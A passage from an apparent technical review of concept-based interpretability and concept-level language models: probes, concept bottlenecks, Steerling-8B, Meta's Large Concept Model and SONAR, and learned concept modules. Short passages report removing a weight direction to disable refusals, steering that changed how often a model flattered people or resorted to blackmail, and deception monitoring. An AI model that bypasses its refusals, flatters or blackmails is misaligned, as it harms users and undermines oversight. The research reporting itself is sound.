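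The stories they used for monitoring are a better test. Each has 32 sentences, and the concept appears in only two, placed between paragraphs. A probe read the latest vector in layer 13 at every word. Averaged over 50 stories, its output rose above 0.5 in the ambitious sentences and fell again afterwards, so the monitor can follow a concept as it comes and goes. A probe on the average of all vectors up to that word did not show this pattern, because the thirty unrelated sentences outweighed the two ambitious ones. But GPT-4o wrote both the stories and the training examples, and the vectors may partly reflect ambitious vocabulary in the current sentence. Testing the probes on text by other authors, with words that signal ambition removed, would help address both problems. A monitor for deception would also have to work on a model that avoids the obvious words.

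### How a concept forms across layers

A monitor also has to read the right layer. Researchers usually pick the layer where a probe or a difference between averages best separates texts with a concept from texts without it. Henry argues that this hides how the concept develops, and instead tracks the separation through the whole model. At each layer, the method takes the difference between the two groups' average vectors and measures how clearly the groups differ along that direction. A "concept allocation zone" is the layers around a peak in this separation, bounded by the low points on either side. Henry also measures how fast the separation changes from layer to layer and how coherent the separating direction is.

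Henry applied this to 35 models and seven concepts, including credibility, causation, negation and moral value. The separation often had several peaks, and within a zone the separating direction kept turning before it settled. A probe from one layer may therefore fit the vectors a few layers later poorly. The number of zones is uncertain because the method has no threshold for what counts as one. It gives weak peaks a low score but keeps them, so some may be random variation.

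Henry had predicted that removing a concept would work best in the middle of its zone, but the experiments did not support this. In some models the choice of layer hardly mattered, because later layers held the concept redundantly. Henry published the paper in May 2026 and corrected or withdrew several of its claims in August.

Directions found this way can still be useful for editing. Henry cites Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that removing one direction from the weights of 13 open models disabled their refusals of harmful requests, with little effect on other abilities. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used averages over stories to find directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and steering with them changed how often the model flattered people or resorted to blackmail. Neither method needed an autoencoder. But later work found a range of directions that affect refusal,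 so removing one may leave others that still produce it.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is meant to close those other routes. Instead of searching for a concept after training, the designer adds a layer with one unit per named concept and lets the model predict only from these units. Koh and colleagues introduced the modern version in 2020 for images. To identify a bird, for instance, their model first estimates properties such as its wing colour and beak shape, then uses only those estimates to choose the species. If x is the image, the model computes

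ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = h(ĉ),

where ĉ holds the concept values and ŷ is the prediction. Training can minimise the sum

prediction error + λ × concept error,

so the model learns to get both the species and its properties right. An expert who sees that the model has mistaken a black wing for a brown one can correct the value of that unit and get a new prediction at once.

Someone originally had to label every training image with every concept, which is expensive. Later methods obtained the labels from other models. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, did this for text. Their classifier (CB-LLM) takes five steps to build:

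1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class. For negative restaurant reviews, one is "overpriced".
2. A sentence embedding model, which turns a text into one vector, scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
3. A correction sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT listed it for a different class from the text's own. Negative scores also become zero.
4. The language model and the new layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores, one unit per concept.
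5. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the units, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at or near zero.

They compared the result with an ordinary classifier built on the same language model, RoBERTa-base:

| Task | Concepts | Ordinary model | Bottleneck, uncorrected scores | Bottleneck, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 208 | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
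| Business reviews (Yelp) | 248 | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| News topics (AGnews) | 216 | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 476 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

With corrected scores, the bottleneck barely reduces performance. People also rated how well each concept's name matched the texts that most activated its unit. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier kind of bottleneck whose concept labels came from a language model, although the two tied on film reviews.

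Editing is simple. Sun and colleagues switched off the unit for "overpriced" because people in different places disagree about prices. In one review, a customer praised the lobster tails but complained about the cost. Without the unit, the concepts for good flavours and generous portions dominated, and the prediction changed from negative to positive. The same happened with 2,726 test reviews, and a separate model judged that 2,162 of them (79%) did describe something as overpriced.

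### When a unit carries more than its name

The other 21% may be mistakes by the judging model, or they may be a sign of leakage, which is when a concept unit passes on information its name doesn't cover. Suppose a unit for "about money" should be close to 1 for texts about loans and for texts about deposits. The network could learn to output 0.91 for loans and 0.99 for deposits. Both values correctly indicate money, but the next layer can use the difference to tell loans from deposits. Someone who sets the unit to exactly 1 for a text about a loan would then change more than they intended.

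Sun and colleagues' correction step can cause this kind of leakage because it uses each review's correct label to set the concept scores. "Amazing flavors" is on the list for positive reviews, so the correction sets its score to zero for a negative review, even one that praises the flavours. Training therefore pushes the unit towards responding to amazing flavours only in reviews that are positive overall. This may explain part of the correction's average accuracy gain of 3.5 points. The distortion isn't complete, since the unit still responds to the lobster review, which is negative. One could measure the distortion by comparing the unit's values in positive and negative reviews that praise the food in the same words.

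Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.99, but combinations of units could still carry extra information, because a layer of 208 units has far more capacity than a choice between positive and negative requires. Sun and colleagues mention a measure from work on images, the number of effective concepts, which is meant to control leakage and make comparisons between bottlenecks fairer. Using few concepts per prediction also gives people an explanation they can read.

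The same name can also mean different things in different datasets. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, in *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, trained bottlenecks to recognise gender and other sensitive attributes. On short biographies, a bottleneck trained on other biographies had an F1 score of 0.92, while one trained on online comments scored 0.11. Ordinary linear probes dropped less, from 0.91 to 0.45. The biographies are labelled with the gender of the person described, and the comments with the groups they mention, so the two units called "female" had learned different concepts, and an editor could not tell this from the name alone.

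### When information goes around the units

Writing text takes far more information than classifying it. Sun and colleagues built a version of Llama-3-8B that generates text, but the only concepts they gave it were each dataset's labels, which ranged from two kinds of sentiment to 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry. The label "sport" is not enough to write a news story from, so they added a second layer without named concepts alongside the bottleneck, and the model predicts each token from both.

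Such a side channel can make the named units irrelevant, because the unnamed layer may carry the topic too. To prevent this, the researchers attached a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the unnamed layer, while training that layer to make the predictions uniform. They discarded the classifier after training. To test whether the concept units controlled the output, they set one unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated text, and used another classifier to check whether the text had the chosen topic or sentiment.

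| Dataset | Number of labels | Successful steering, without this training | Successful steering, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 57% | 82% |
| Business reviews | 2 | 69% | 95% |
| News | 4 | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 21% | 76% |

The named units detected the right label in 94% to 99% of texts with or without the extra training. Without it, the unit for sport reliably detected texts about sport, but setting it often failed to make the model write about sport. A bottleneck with accurate units can therefore still have little control over the output. Amnesic probing found a similar gap in BERT, which can encode information without using it.

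Even after the extra training, the unnamed layer can carry details finer than the labels, such as whether the sport is tennis or football. An editor can choose the topic but can't inspect most of what the model writes about it. The text also became somewhat less fluent. Sun and colleagues found that its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 6.62 to 13.03 for business reviews and from 12.52 to 18.25 for news. They consider such differences small, since text that isn't fluent can score around 500.

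*Concept Layers* (2025) criticises this design for being specific to one task and for placing the bottleneck at the last layer. A general assistant would need a much larger set of concepts.

### A general model with 133,000 concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes an attempt at this scale. Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters that the company trained with its concepts in place, on 1.35 trillion tokens. It generates text by diffusion, a method that can fill in several tokens at a time. The model splits its vectors into three parts:

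- about 33,000 known concepts, for which training supplied labels;
- about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model learned without labels;
- a residual for everything else.

The concepts affect the output through a linear step, so each possible token's score is the sum of contributions from individual concepts and the residual. If the score for "loan" is 5, a person might see that 3 came from a lending concept, 1 from a formal-writing concept and 1 from the residual. Setting the lending concept to zero would lower the score to 2, before any effects on later text.

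Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) uses these concepts to audit harmful answers. After a prompt leads the model to write instructions for an explosive device, a person looks up which concepts contributed most to the answer and suppresses them. Nguyen's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also adds and combines concepts, so an editor can control more than one at a time.

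On seven benchmarks, Steerling's average was higher than those of LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, which used more computation in training. This shows that a model with a large concept layer can work reasonably well, though the other two models date from 2023. To measure how much the concept layer lowers performance, Guide Labs would have to train the same model without it, since the three models also differ in their data and in how they generate text.

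Guide Labs reports that known and discovered concepts together supply more than 84% of the contribution to each token, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes the discovered concepts, which make up about three quarters of the list and had no names when training began. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes some that people have since identified, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. People have to interpret these after training, as they do with autoencoder features. The release doesn't give the share from the 33,000 known concepts alone, which would show how much of the contribution comes from concepts named in advance.

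The known concepts detect their subjects with an AUC of 96.2%, meaning that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it 96.2% of the time. But most concepts are rare, so most of the texts a detector flags can be false alarms. A detector with this AUC might catch 80% of the texts that contain a concept and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. If 100 texts out of 100,000 contained the concept, it would find 80 of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 others. An auditor could use it to rank texts, but not to decide automatically which ones to block.

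### What a bottleneck can guarantee

In a bottleneck with no side channel, the prediction depends only on the concept values, so two reviews with the same values must get the same prediction, however much their wording differs. Probes and autoencoders can't guarantee this, because the model still uses its whole vector, not just the part being read. Sun and colleagues' classifier does guarantee it, but their text generator and Steerling don't, because each has a second path to the output. Steerling's designers can at least measure how much goes along its second path.

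The guarantee applies to the units' values, not their names. It still formally holds when there is leakage, because everything passes through the units, but a person who relies on the names may misunderstand what passed. The guarantee also covers only the steps after the concept layer. An editor can see that "overpriced" led the model to classify a review as negative, but an ordinary transformer computes the unit's value, and explaining why it computed that value takes the same methods as in any other model.

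All of this is consistent with ordinary vectors already containing concepts. When Sun and colleagues trained a standard Llama-3-8B to recognise the labels directly, it did so with 94.9% to 99.2% accuracy, practically the same as the named units. A bottleneck of this kind also computes its concepts from a transformer's vectors, so it can only work if those vectors already contain the information. The bottleneck adds a fixed place where a person can find a concept and change it.

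## What changes when a model predicts sentence vectors instead of tokens?

Meta's Large Concept Model (LCM), released in December 2024, makes its predictions in a separate concept space, whereas a model with a concept bottleneck still reads and writes tokens. The LCM reads a sequence of vectors, one for each sentence, and predicts the vector of the next sentence. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as "an abstract atomic idea" and in practice treats each sentence as one concept.

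Barrault and colleagues base their argument on how people plan. Someone preparing a fifteen-minute talk usually outlines the ideas without writing out every word, and could give the same talk in different words or another language. The researchers accept that token models may learn a hierarchy of ideas implicitly, but they expect a model with an explicit hierarchy to write more coherent long texts. But a sentence is much smaller than an item in a talk's outline, so predicting sentences is only one step up from predicting words.

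### From text to vectors and back

The system works in four steps:

1. A separate program splits the text into sentences and breaks up any that are longer than about 200 characters.
2. An existing encoder called SONAR turns each sentence into a vector with 1,024 entries.
3. A transformer reads the vectors so far and predicts the next one.
4. SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector into text.

Training changes only the transformer in the third step. To teach it when to stop, the researchers added the sentence "End of text." to every training document. The model stops writing when it predicts a vector close enough to that sentence's vector. Because the third step involves no words, the decoder can turn the same predicted vector into English, Welsh or Burmese.

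### What a SONAR vector is made of

Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, started from NLLB, a translation model with a 24-layer transformer encoder and a 24-layer decoder. The encoder produces a contextual embedding for every token in a sentence, and in ordinary translation the decoder can attend to all of them. SONAR averages them into one vector,

s = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n,

where h₁ to hₙ are the encoder's outputs for the sentence's n tokens. The decoder then has to write the whole sentence from s. The LCM's separate concept space is therefore built from contextual embeddings.

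SONAR does add further training, which rewards correct translation, a small distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation, and the ability to restore a corrupted sentence. To measure the effect, Duquenne and colleagues checked how often the vector nearest to a sentence's own was not that of its English translation. In a harder version, they added decoys, such as English sentences with a changed name or number. They also scored how closely the decoder reproduced the original sentence. These are averages over 200 languages:

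| Model | Wrong match | Wrong match with decoys | Reproduction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, without the new training | 3.7% | 49.6% | 39.0 |
| SONAR, with a fine-tuned decoder | 1.4% | 15.2% | 41.7 |
| Version trained to translate and to copy its input exactly | 15.9% | 65.7% | 94.6 |

NLLB's vectors already matched translations well, so they contained most of the shared meaning before SONAR's training. That training helped most with the decoys, making small differences in meaning much easier to read from a single vector.

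The version in the last row reproduced its input almost perfectly, but its vectors for translations were further apart, presumably because they also held the exact wording. SONAR keeps less of the exact wording so that translations have closer vectors. In one example, a long sentence about diabetes research was decoded with its names intact, but "cautioned" had become "warned" and "early days" had become "early stages".

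Averaging the late vectors of an ordinary language model would probably work less well, since they mostly carry information about the next token. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) argues that the average is also biased toward the next token, and that the values inside attention heads encode sentence meaning better.

### The average of two good sentences

The simplest LCM learns by regression, minimising the squared distance between the predicted vector and the real one. This goes wrong when a text could continue in several ways.

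Suppose that after "She opened the door", half of all texts continue with "It was raining" and half with "The hall was empty". Let their vectors be A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 2). The average loss of a prediction p is

½‖p − A‖² + ½‖p − B‖².

| Prediction | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Midpoint (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

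When two next sentences are equally likely, regression pushes the model towards the midpoint between their vectors, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. A token model avoids this problem because it can give "It" and "The" a probability of 50% each, pick one, and continue.

Barrault and colleagues found signs of this averaging. On a set of short stories, the regression model's vectors were closer to the real next sentence than those of the best alternative (a distance of 0.177, compared with 0.233). But when the researchers decoded the vectors into text and encoded that text again, the regression model lost its advantage (0.237, compared with 0.231).

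### Diffusion and quantization

One remedy is diffusion, a method familiar from image generators. During training, the researchers mix the real next vector x with random noise ε,

z = αx + σε, where α² + σ² = 1,

and the model learns to recover x from z and the preceding sentences. To write a sentence, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 40 steps.

In the example, suppose the noisy vector is z = (1.2, 0.6). When most of it is noise (σ² = 0.9), the best estimate of x is (1.21, 0.79), still near the midpoint. When little of it is noise (σ² = 0.2), the best estimate is (1.99, 0.01), almost exactly A. The estimate approaches a single sentence as the noise falls, and a different random start can lead to B instead. Barrault and colleagues built one version with a single transformer (One-Tower) and another in which one transformer processes the context and a second removes the noise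 (Two-Tower).

The other remedy is quantization, which replaces each vector with a sum of entries from 64 lists of 8,192 vectors. The first entry gives a rough approximation, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error. The model can then choose among a limited number of entries at each step, much as a token model chooses among tokens. However, before any adjustment to the decoder, sentences rebuilt from all 64 entries reached only about 70% of the reproduction score of sentences rebuilt from the original vectors.

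The researchers trained all these versions with about 1.6 billion parameters, then tuned them to write stories. For comparison, they trained a small Llama-style token model with 1.4 billion parameters on the same texts. ROUGE-L measures how many words a text shares with a reference text in the same order. The coherence score runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 23.69 | 0.482 |
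| Quantized, predicting list entries | 28.01 | 0.704 |
| Quantized, predicting vectors | 30.87 | 0.847 |
| Diffusion, One-Tower | 33.40 | 0.968 |
| Diffusion, Two-Tower | 33.64 | 0.938 |
| Token model | 34.88 | 0.984 |

Diffusion solved most of the problem, but the token model still did better on both measures with slightly fewer parameters.

### The seven-billion-parameter model

Barrault and colleagues then enlarged the Two-Tower version to 7 billion parameters and trained it on about 2.7 trillion tokens of text, or 142.4 billion sentences. They compared it with token models of similar size, all tuned to follow instructions, on writing summaries and on expanding summaries into longer texts. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

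| Task | LCM | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN DailyMail) | 36.47 | 34.97 | 36.06 | 31.14 |
| Very short news summaries (XSum) | 23.71 | 20.35 | 21.22 | 18.20 |
| Long documents, cut to 5% | 26.88 | 37.67 | 21.36 | 25.21 |
| Long documents, cut to 20% | 31.74 | 46.92 | 28.82 | 33.32 |
| Expanding CNN DailyMail summaries | 30.85 | 37.76 | 34.24 | 35.54 |
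| Expanding XSum summaries | 23.82 | 28.84 | 29.31 | 17.89 |

The LCM led on news summaries by this measure, but not by others. On XSum, it scored 0.284 and Llama scored 0.658 on a classifier that estimates whether a summary captures the main ideas. Barrault and colleagues suggest that such classifiers give higher scores to text written by language models. That is plausible, since the human summaries scored only 0.418. But the LCM scored even lower, and its fluency score was 0.683, compared with 0.987 for the human summaries.

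The long documents, of about 5,000 words each, are a better test of the planning argument, and Llama scored 11 to 15 points higher than the LCM on them. The LCM's training data included few long documents, and the researchers suspect that Llama's may have included the test data. The LCM did better than Llama on one measure, whether the source supports everything in the summary (0.628 to 0.488 for the shortest summaries).

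The researchers also tested planning by training an LCM to predict a vector for each paragraph's topic before writing the paragraph. Llama graded the coherence of its texts from 0 to 5, and they averaged 2.82, compared with 2.74 for the same kind of model without plans. The difference is statistically significant but small, so there is only weak evidence so far that explicit levels make long texts more coherent. There is also little evidence about knowledge or reasoning, because the researchers ran no standard tests such as MMLU, an omission that *Distillation of Meta's Large Concept Models Paper* calls disappointing.

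### Languages the LCM never trained on

The clearest gain is in transfer to other languages. Barrault and colleagues trained the LCM only on English, then had it summarise news in 42 languages. Its ROUGE-L score was above 20 in several languages that have little training data available, including Burmese, Hausa, Welsh and Southern Pashto, and 30.4 in Vietnamese.

On the six tested languages that both systems officially support, the LCM averaged 20.2 and Llama 19.7. Almost all of that gap comes from English, where the LCM led by 23.5 to 20.7. Without English, both average about 19.5. The LCM's overall advantage over Llama must therefore lie mainly in languages that Llama doesn't officially support.

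SONAR had learned from translations in 200 languages, so only the transformer in the middle had not been trained on them. The patching experiments showed that ordinary language models also share many concepts across languages. SONAR adds a decoder that can write in all 200 languages, including those an ordinary model handles poorly.

### Learning through the decoder

Regression fails because it rewards a vector for being close to the right one, whatever text it decodes to. Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, keep the sentence vectors but change the loss. Their model predicts a vector, and SONAR's decoder uses it to assign probabilities to the tokens of the real next sentence. Training minimises

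L = −(sum of log p(token | predicted vector, earlier tokens in the sentence)).

The decoder stays fixed, but the error passes back through it to the model. In the example, a midpoint that decodes to nonsense now has a high loss. A vector has a low loss if the decoder assigns high probability to both "It was raining" and "The hall was empty" when given that vector. The decoder can then select one of the two sentences when it generates the first word.

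They trained models in five sizes, from 39 million to 900 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The sizes are those of the matching token models. The largest SONAR-LLM has about 700 million trainable parameters because it doesn't have to learn token embeddings or a decoder. GPT-4o graded the stories from the largest models:

| Model | Grammar | Coherence | Plot | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
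| Token model | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Diffusion LCM | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Regression LCM | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

When the models wrote only the third sentence of a story, SONAR-LLM matched the token model's ROUGE-L score of 39.4. Although predicting sentence vectors is meant to improve long texts, SONAR-LLM's whole stories were clearly worse than the token model's, perhaps because small errors build up from one sentence to the next.

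Dragunov and colleagues also fitted the formula L(N) = aN^(−α) + b to each kind of model, where N is the number of trainable parameters and b is the loss that remains however large the model gets. The exponent α was 0.724 for the token model, 0.596 for SONAR-LLM, 0.525 for the regression LCM and 0.515 for the diffusion LCM. The token model gained the most from size, at least on children's stories. By these fits, doubling the parameters removes 39% of its reducible loss, compared with 34% for SONAR-LLM and about 30% for the LCMs.

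A test on news summaries used models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on a broader mix of texts. On XSum, SONAR-LLM scored 18.5 on ROUGE-L, compared with 20.2 for the token model and 12.0 for the diffusion LCM. On CNN DailyMail, where good summaries reuse more of the article's wording, SONAR-LLM scored 15.5, compared with up to 19.3 for the token model and 10.1 for the diffusion LCM. The diffusion LCM did much better in Meta's own experiments, which used far more text, so these small-scale comparisons may understate what it can do.

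### Adding pictures and video

A concept space that doesn't depend on words could also represent pictures. Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026) tested this in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*. They trained an image encoder to produce, for each picture or video, a vector close to SONAR's vector for its caption. They used about 14 million captioned examples and left SONAR unchanged.

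They then gave the new vectors to an LCM trained only on English text, and it could describe videos without further training. On one set of videos, its ROUGE-L score was 25.5, compared with 27.4 for the best of the vision models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It did worse at summarising longer videos, scoring 21.5 compared with 29.1.

To test whether the LCM used visual information, Qiu and colleagues decoded each clip's vector into a caption, then encoded the caption back into a vector for the LCM. This made the summaries worse, and results with the captions got worse as videos got longer. The original vectors therefore held useful information that the captions lacked, though decoding errors may have caused some of the loss.

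V-LCM, a version trained further on pictures and questions, outperformed two vision models of similar size in 61 of 62 languages, all except Dutch. Its training and test tasks came from the same collection, which probably helped. It did poorly where exact details matter. It scored 34.1 on questions about images of documents, compared with 57.4 for the best model, probably because a single vector can hardly keep every word on a page. On multiple-choice science questions, it got 76.2% right, compared with 93.1%.

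These experiments support the idea that a separate representation makes it easier to connect a text model to the world, because the LCM itself needed no retraining to process video. But training the connection took millions of examples, and Qiu and colleagues didn't train an ordinary language model on the same examples for comparison.

Some of SONAR's weaknesses may be fixable. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, OmniSONAR, which covers thousands of languages as well as speech, code and mathematical expressions. Qiu and colleagues report that it lowers the rate of wrong matches with decoys from 15.27% to 6.14%. Janeiro and colleagues trained a language model, Spectrum, to read OmniSONAR vectors using only English text, and report that its abilities carry over to thousands of languages.

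### Shorter sequences and lost details

Predicting sentences also reduces the computation needed to process long texts. In a transformer, the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. A text of 4,096 tokens with 60 tokens per sentence has only about 68 sentences, so attention compares fewer than 5,000 pairs of positions instead of nearly 17 million. The encoder and decoder add some computation back. Dragunov and colleagues calculate that, with models of 600 million parameters, SONAR-LLM starts to need less computation than a token model at about 4,096 tokens. But 60 tokens is long for a sentence. Barrault and colleagues assume 10 to 20, and the savings would then probably begin only in longer texts. Both papers report theoretical operation counts, not measured running times.

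The savings come with a loss of detail. Barrault and colleagues added noise to the SONAR vectors of 50 million pieces of text and checked how much of the meaning survived decoding. The most fragile 5% were typically links, references, identification codes and numbers, or text that mixed languages. An LCM's predictions are never exact, so the model is likely to get such details wrong even when the rest of the sentence is right. Training the decoder on noisy vectors made it more robust and raised its score for reproducing ordinary web text from 75.7 to 87.5.

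SONAR-LLM had similar trouble finding a number in a long text and repeating it exactly. It succeeded 21.6% of the time with the original decoder and 41% when the decoder was trained with the rest of the model, so the vectors held more about the numbers than the original decoder could recover. Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026) found in *Forewarned Is Forearmed* that some entries of SONAR's vectors are especially sensitive to small changes. They built a detector for faulty decoding that checks whether a sentence stays the same when SONAR encodes and decodes it repeatedly. Such a detector could warn a user about a garbled sentence, but it would have more trouble catching a wrong number in a well-formed one.

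Sentence boundaries are also a poor guide to where one idea ends and another begins. The LCM treats "She opened the door, and it was raining" as one concept, but would treat the same content as two concepts if it were written as two sentences. Barrault and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence of more than 120 characters might reasonably count as several concepts, and that splitting it doesn't reliably separate them. ConceptLM, the model in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), instead learns concepts for stretches of tokens shorter than a sentence.

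Barrault and colleagues also point out that most sentences in a large collection of text occur only once. A sentence vector stays much the same across languages, but it can rarely be reused the way a concept of a bank or a loan can. The LCM can't combine separate vectors for BANK and LOAN, because SONAR has already merged both concepts with the rest of the sentence into one vector.

SONAR also encodes each sentence separately, so "They met at the bank" gets the same vector whether the previous sentence describes a river or a loan. The LCM's transformer has to use the vectors of earlier sentences to determine which kind of bank is meant, so it still builds contextual embeddings, but of sentences instead of tokens.

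## What does a learned concept module add to a token model?

A learned concept module sits between the layers of an ordinary language model. It summarises each short stretch of text as one vector, predicts the next summary, and passes the prediction to the layers that generate the tokens. The module learns its concepts together with the rest of the model, whereas the Large Concept Model takes its sentence vectors from a separate encoder.

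Models with a learned concept module usually predict text better than ordinary models that use about the same amount of computation. The module may help because it adds parameters with little extra computation, because it gives the model a harder and more instructive task, or because its concepts are better than those ordinary models form. The experiments support the first explanation best and the last one least.

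### The argument for predicting abstractions

Next-token prediction trains a model only on how well it predicts tokens, so any abstractions it forms arise because they help with that task. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) accepts that ordinary models form abstractions but calls them an indirect by-product, because no part of the training objective concerns how meaning develops over several tokens. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) adds that many tokens, such as "the" and "a", carry little meaning, so a model needs a great deal of text to learn high-level ideas. If this is right, a model that also has to predict abstractions should learn more from the same text.

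The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a general version of this idea in 2022, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA predicts a representation of the missing or future input instead of the input itself. For example, a model that predicts the pixels in a video of a tree in the wind must predict where every leaf will be, which nobody can do. A model that predicts a representation can keep the tree and leave out the exact positions of the leaves. Researchers have used this design for images and video, and the Intern-NCP Team presents its model as an extension of the principle to language.

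The analogy is only partial. Text also has unpredictable details, such as whether a writer chooses "big" or "large", but a token model can divide the probability between the two words. The new models still have to predict every detail because they keep next-token prediction as a training objective. A model trained only to predict its own representations could succeed by giving every input the same one. Next-token prediction prevents this because such a representation would be useless for predicting tokens.

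### From four tokens to a predicted concept

Liu, Song and colleagues introduced ConceptLM in February 2026, in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*. Its successor, NCP-ArchPreview ("ArchPreview" below), followed in September from an overlapping group in Shanghai. Both work in five steps:

1. The first part of the model, the encoder, turns tokens into vectors in the usual way.
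2. The model averages the vectors of every four neighbouring tokens. This average is the concept.
3. It cuts the average into segments and matches each one to the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of typical values for that segment.
4. The concept module, a stack of transformer layers, reads the averages so far. For each segment of the next average, it assigns probabilities to the codebook entries, then averages the entries using these probabilities as weights.
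5. The model adds this predicted concept to the vectors from which the last part, the decoder, predicts the next four tokens.

An example is the text "She opened the door and it was raining", with one token for each word. After "door", the module has one complete span and predicts the concept for "and it was raining". In this example, vectors have two entries, each entry is its own segment, and both codebooks contain the values 0 and 2.

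| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Real average for "and it was raining" | (1.8, 0.4) |
| Nearest codebook entries | (2, 0) |
| Module's probability for the value 2 | 75% in the first segment, 25% in the second |
| Predicted concept | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Squared distance from prediction to real average | 0.10 |
| Squared distance from codebook entries to real average | 0.20 |

The model adds (1.5, 0.5) to its vectors at "door", "and", "it" and "was", the positions from which it predicts "and", "it", "was" and "raining". It never uses the real average at these positions, because that would reveal the tokens it has to predict. The first three positions in a text get no concept, because no span is complete yet.

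Training minimises

L = L_token + α L_concept + β L_codebook,

where α and β are weights. L_token is the ordinary next-token loss. L_concept is the average squared distance between predicted and real concepts, and L_codebook is the average squared distance between real concepts and their nearest entries. In ArchPreview, the codebook loss changes only the codebooks, moving their entries towards the vectors they stand for. The concept loss trains the module and the encoder but treats the real average as fixed, so the encoder can't lower the loss by making its own targets easier to hit.

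### What "concept" means here

A concept in these models is the average of the model's vectors over a fixed span of four tokens. The span boundaries don't depend on meaning. Adding "Then" to the start of the example would make the spans "Then she opened the" and "door and it was", and neither of the original concepts would remain, though a concept in the ordinary sense should survive such a change.

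The average may not contain any context. In the main GPT-2 versions of ConceptLM, Liu and colleagues put the module before the first layer, so the concepts are averages of vectors that haven't passed through attention. In their Pythia and Llama versions, the module comes after one layer. ArchPreview's module comes after the first 16 of 32 token layers, so its concepts do contain context.

The codebooks can express far more distinctions than anyone could need. ArchPreview has 32 codebooks with 128 entries each, so the number of possible combinations is

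128³² = 2²²⁴ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁶⁷.

With a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, there are only about 10²⁰ possible four-token spans. The codebooks therefore don't force the model to group spans under a limited set of shared ideas. The model does reuse individual entries, but there are only 4,096 of them, and each describes just one of the 32 segments.

The concepts are also less discrete than the term "concept vocabulary" suggests. The module outputs an average of all the entries instead of choosing one, and training compares that average with the real, continuous vector. When two continuations are equally likely, training therefore pushes the output toward the midpoint of their vectors, as in the simplest Large Concept Model. This does less harm here because the decoder still chooses the words one token at a time. But the predicted concept doesn't show which two continuations are likely, because different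 pairs can have the same midpoint. For example, (1, 1) is the midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and also of (0, 0) and (2, 2).

### Results from 5.73 trillion tokens

The Intern-NCP Team based ArchPreview on OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, and trained it on the same data. ArchPreview has 8.9 billion parameters, with eight concept layers between 16 encoder layers and 16 decoder layers. The first training stage used 5.73 trillion tokens, and ArchPreview reached OLMo's final loss after 51.3% of them. By the end, its loss was 0.091 lower than OLMo's, equivalent to about 9% lower perplexity. A second stage used 100 billion tokens from a different mix of data.

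| Average score | OLMo, stage one | ArchPreview, stage one | OLMo, stage two | ArchPreview, stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 benchmarks | 46.59 | 49.04 | 56.98 | 57.57 |
| Mathematics | 20.79 | 24.54 | 55.63 | 57.39 |
| Code | 25.15 | 27.79 | 39.42 | 38.77 |
| Multiple-choice science | 84.47 | 86.93 | 89.65 | 88.67 |

ArchPreview's overall advantage over OLMo fell from 2.45 points to 0.59, and ArchPreview became slightly worse than OLMo at code. Both models trained on the same second-stage data, only about 10% of which was code, so the shortage of code that the team points to doesn't explain why ArchPreview did worse.

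A lower loss doesn't guarantee higher scores either. Of the three versions of the second stage that the team tried, those with lower training loss did worse on most benchmarks. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge that isn't included in the headline average, ArchPreview scored 40.28 after the first stage and OLMo scored 48.49.

The headline comparison also can't show how much the concepts contributed, because the models differ in other ways. ArchPreview has about 25% more parameters in its layers than OLMo, uses about 6% more computation per token, and has extra connections between layers. The team trained most of ArchPreview's parameters with Muon, a recent optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes), and compared it with the OLMo model that other developers had released. Unless those developers also used Muon, the optimizer may account for part of the difference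 in results.

### Cheap parameters and better connections

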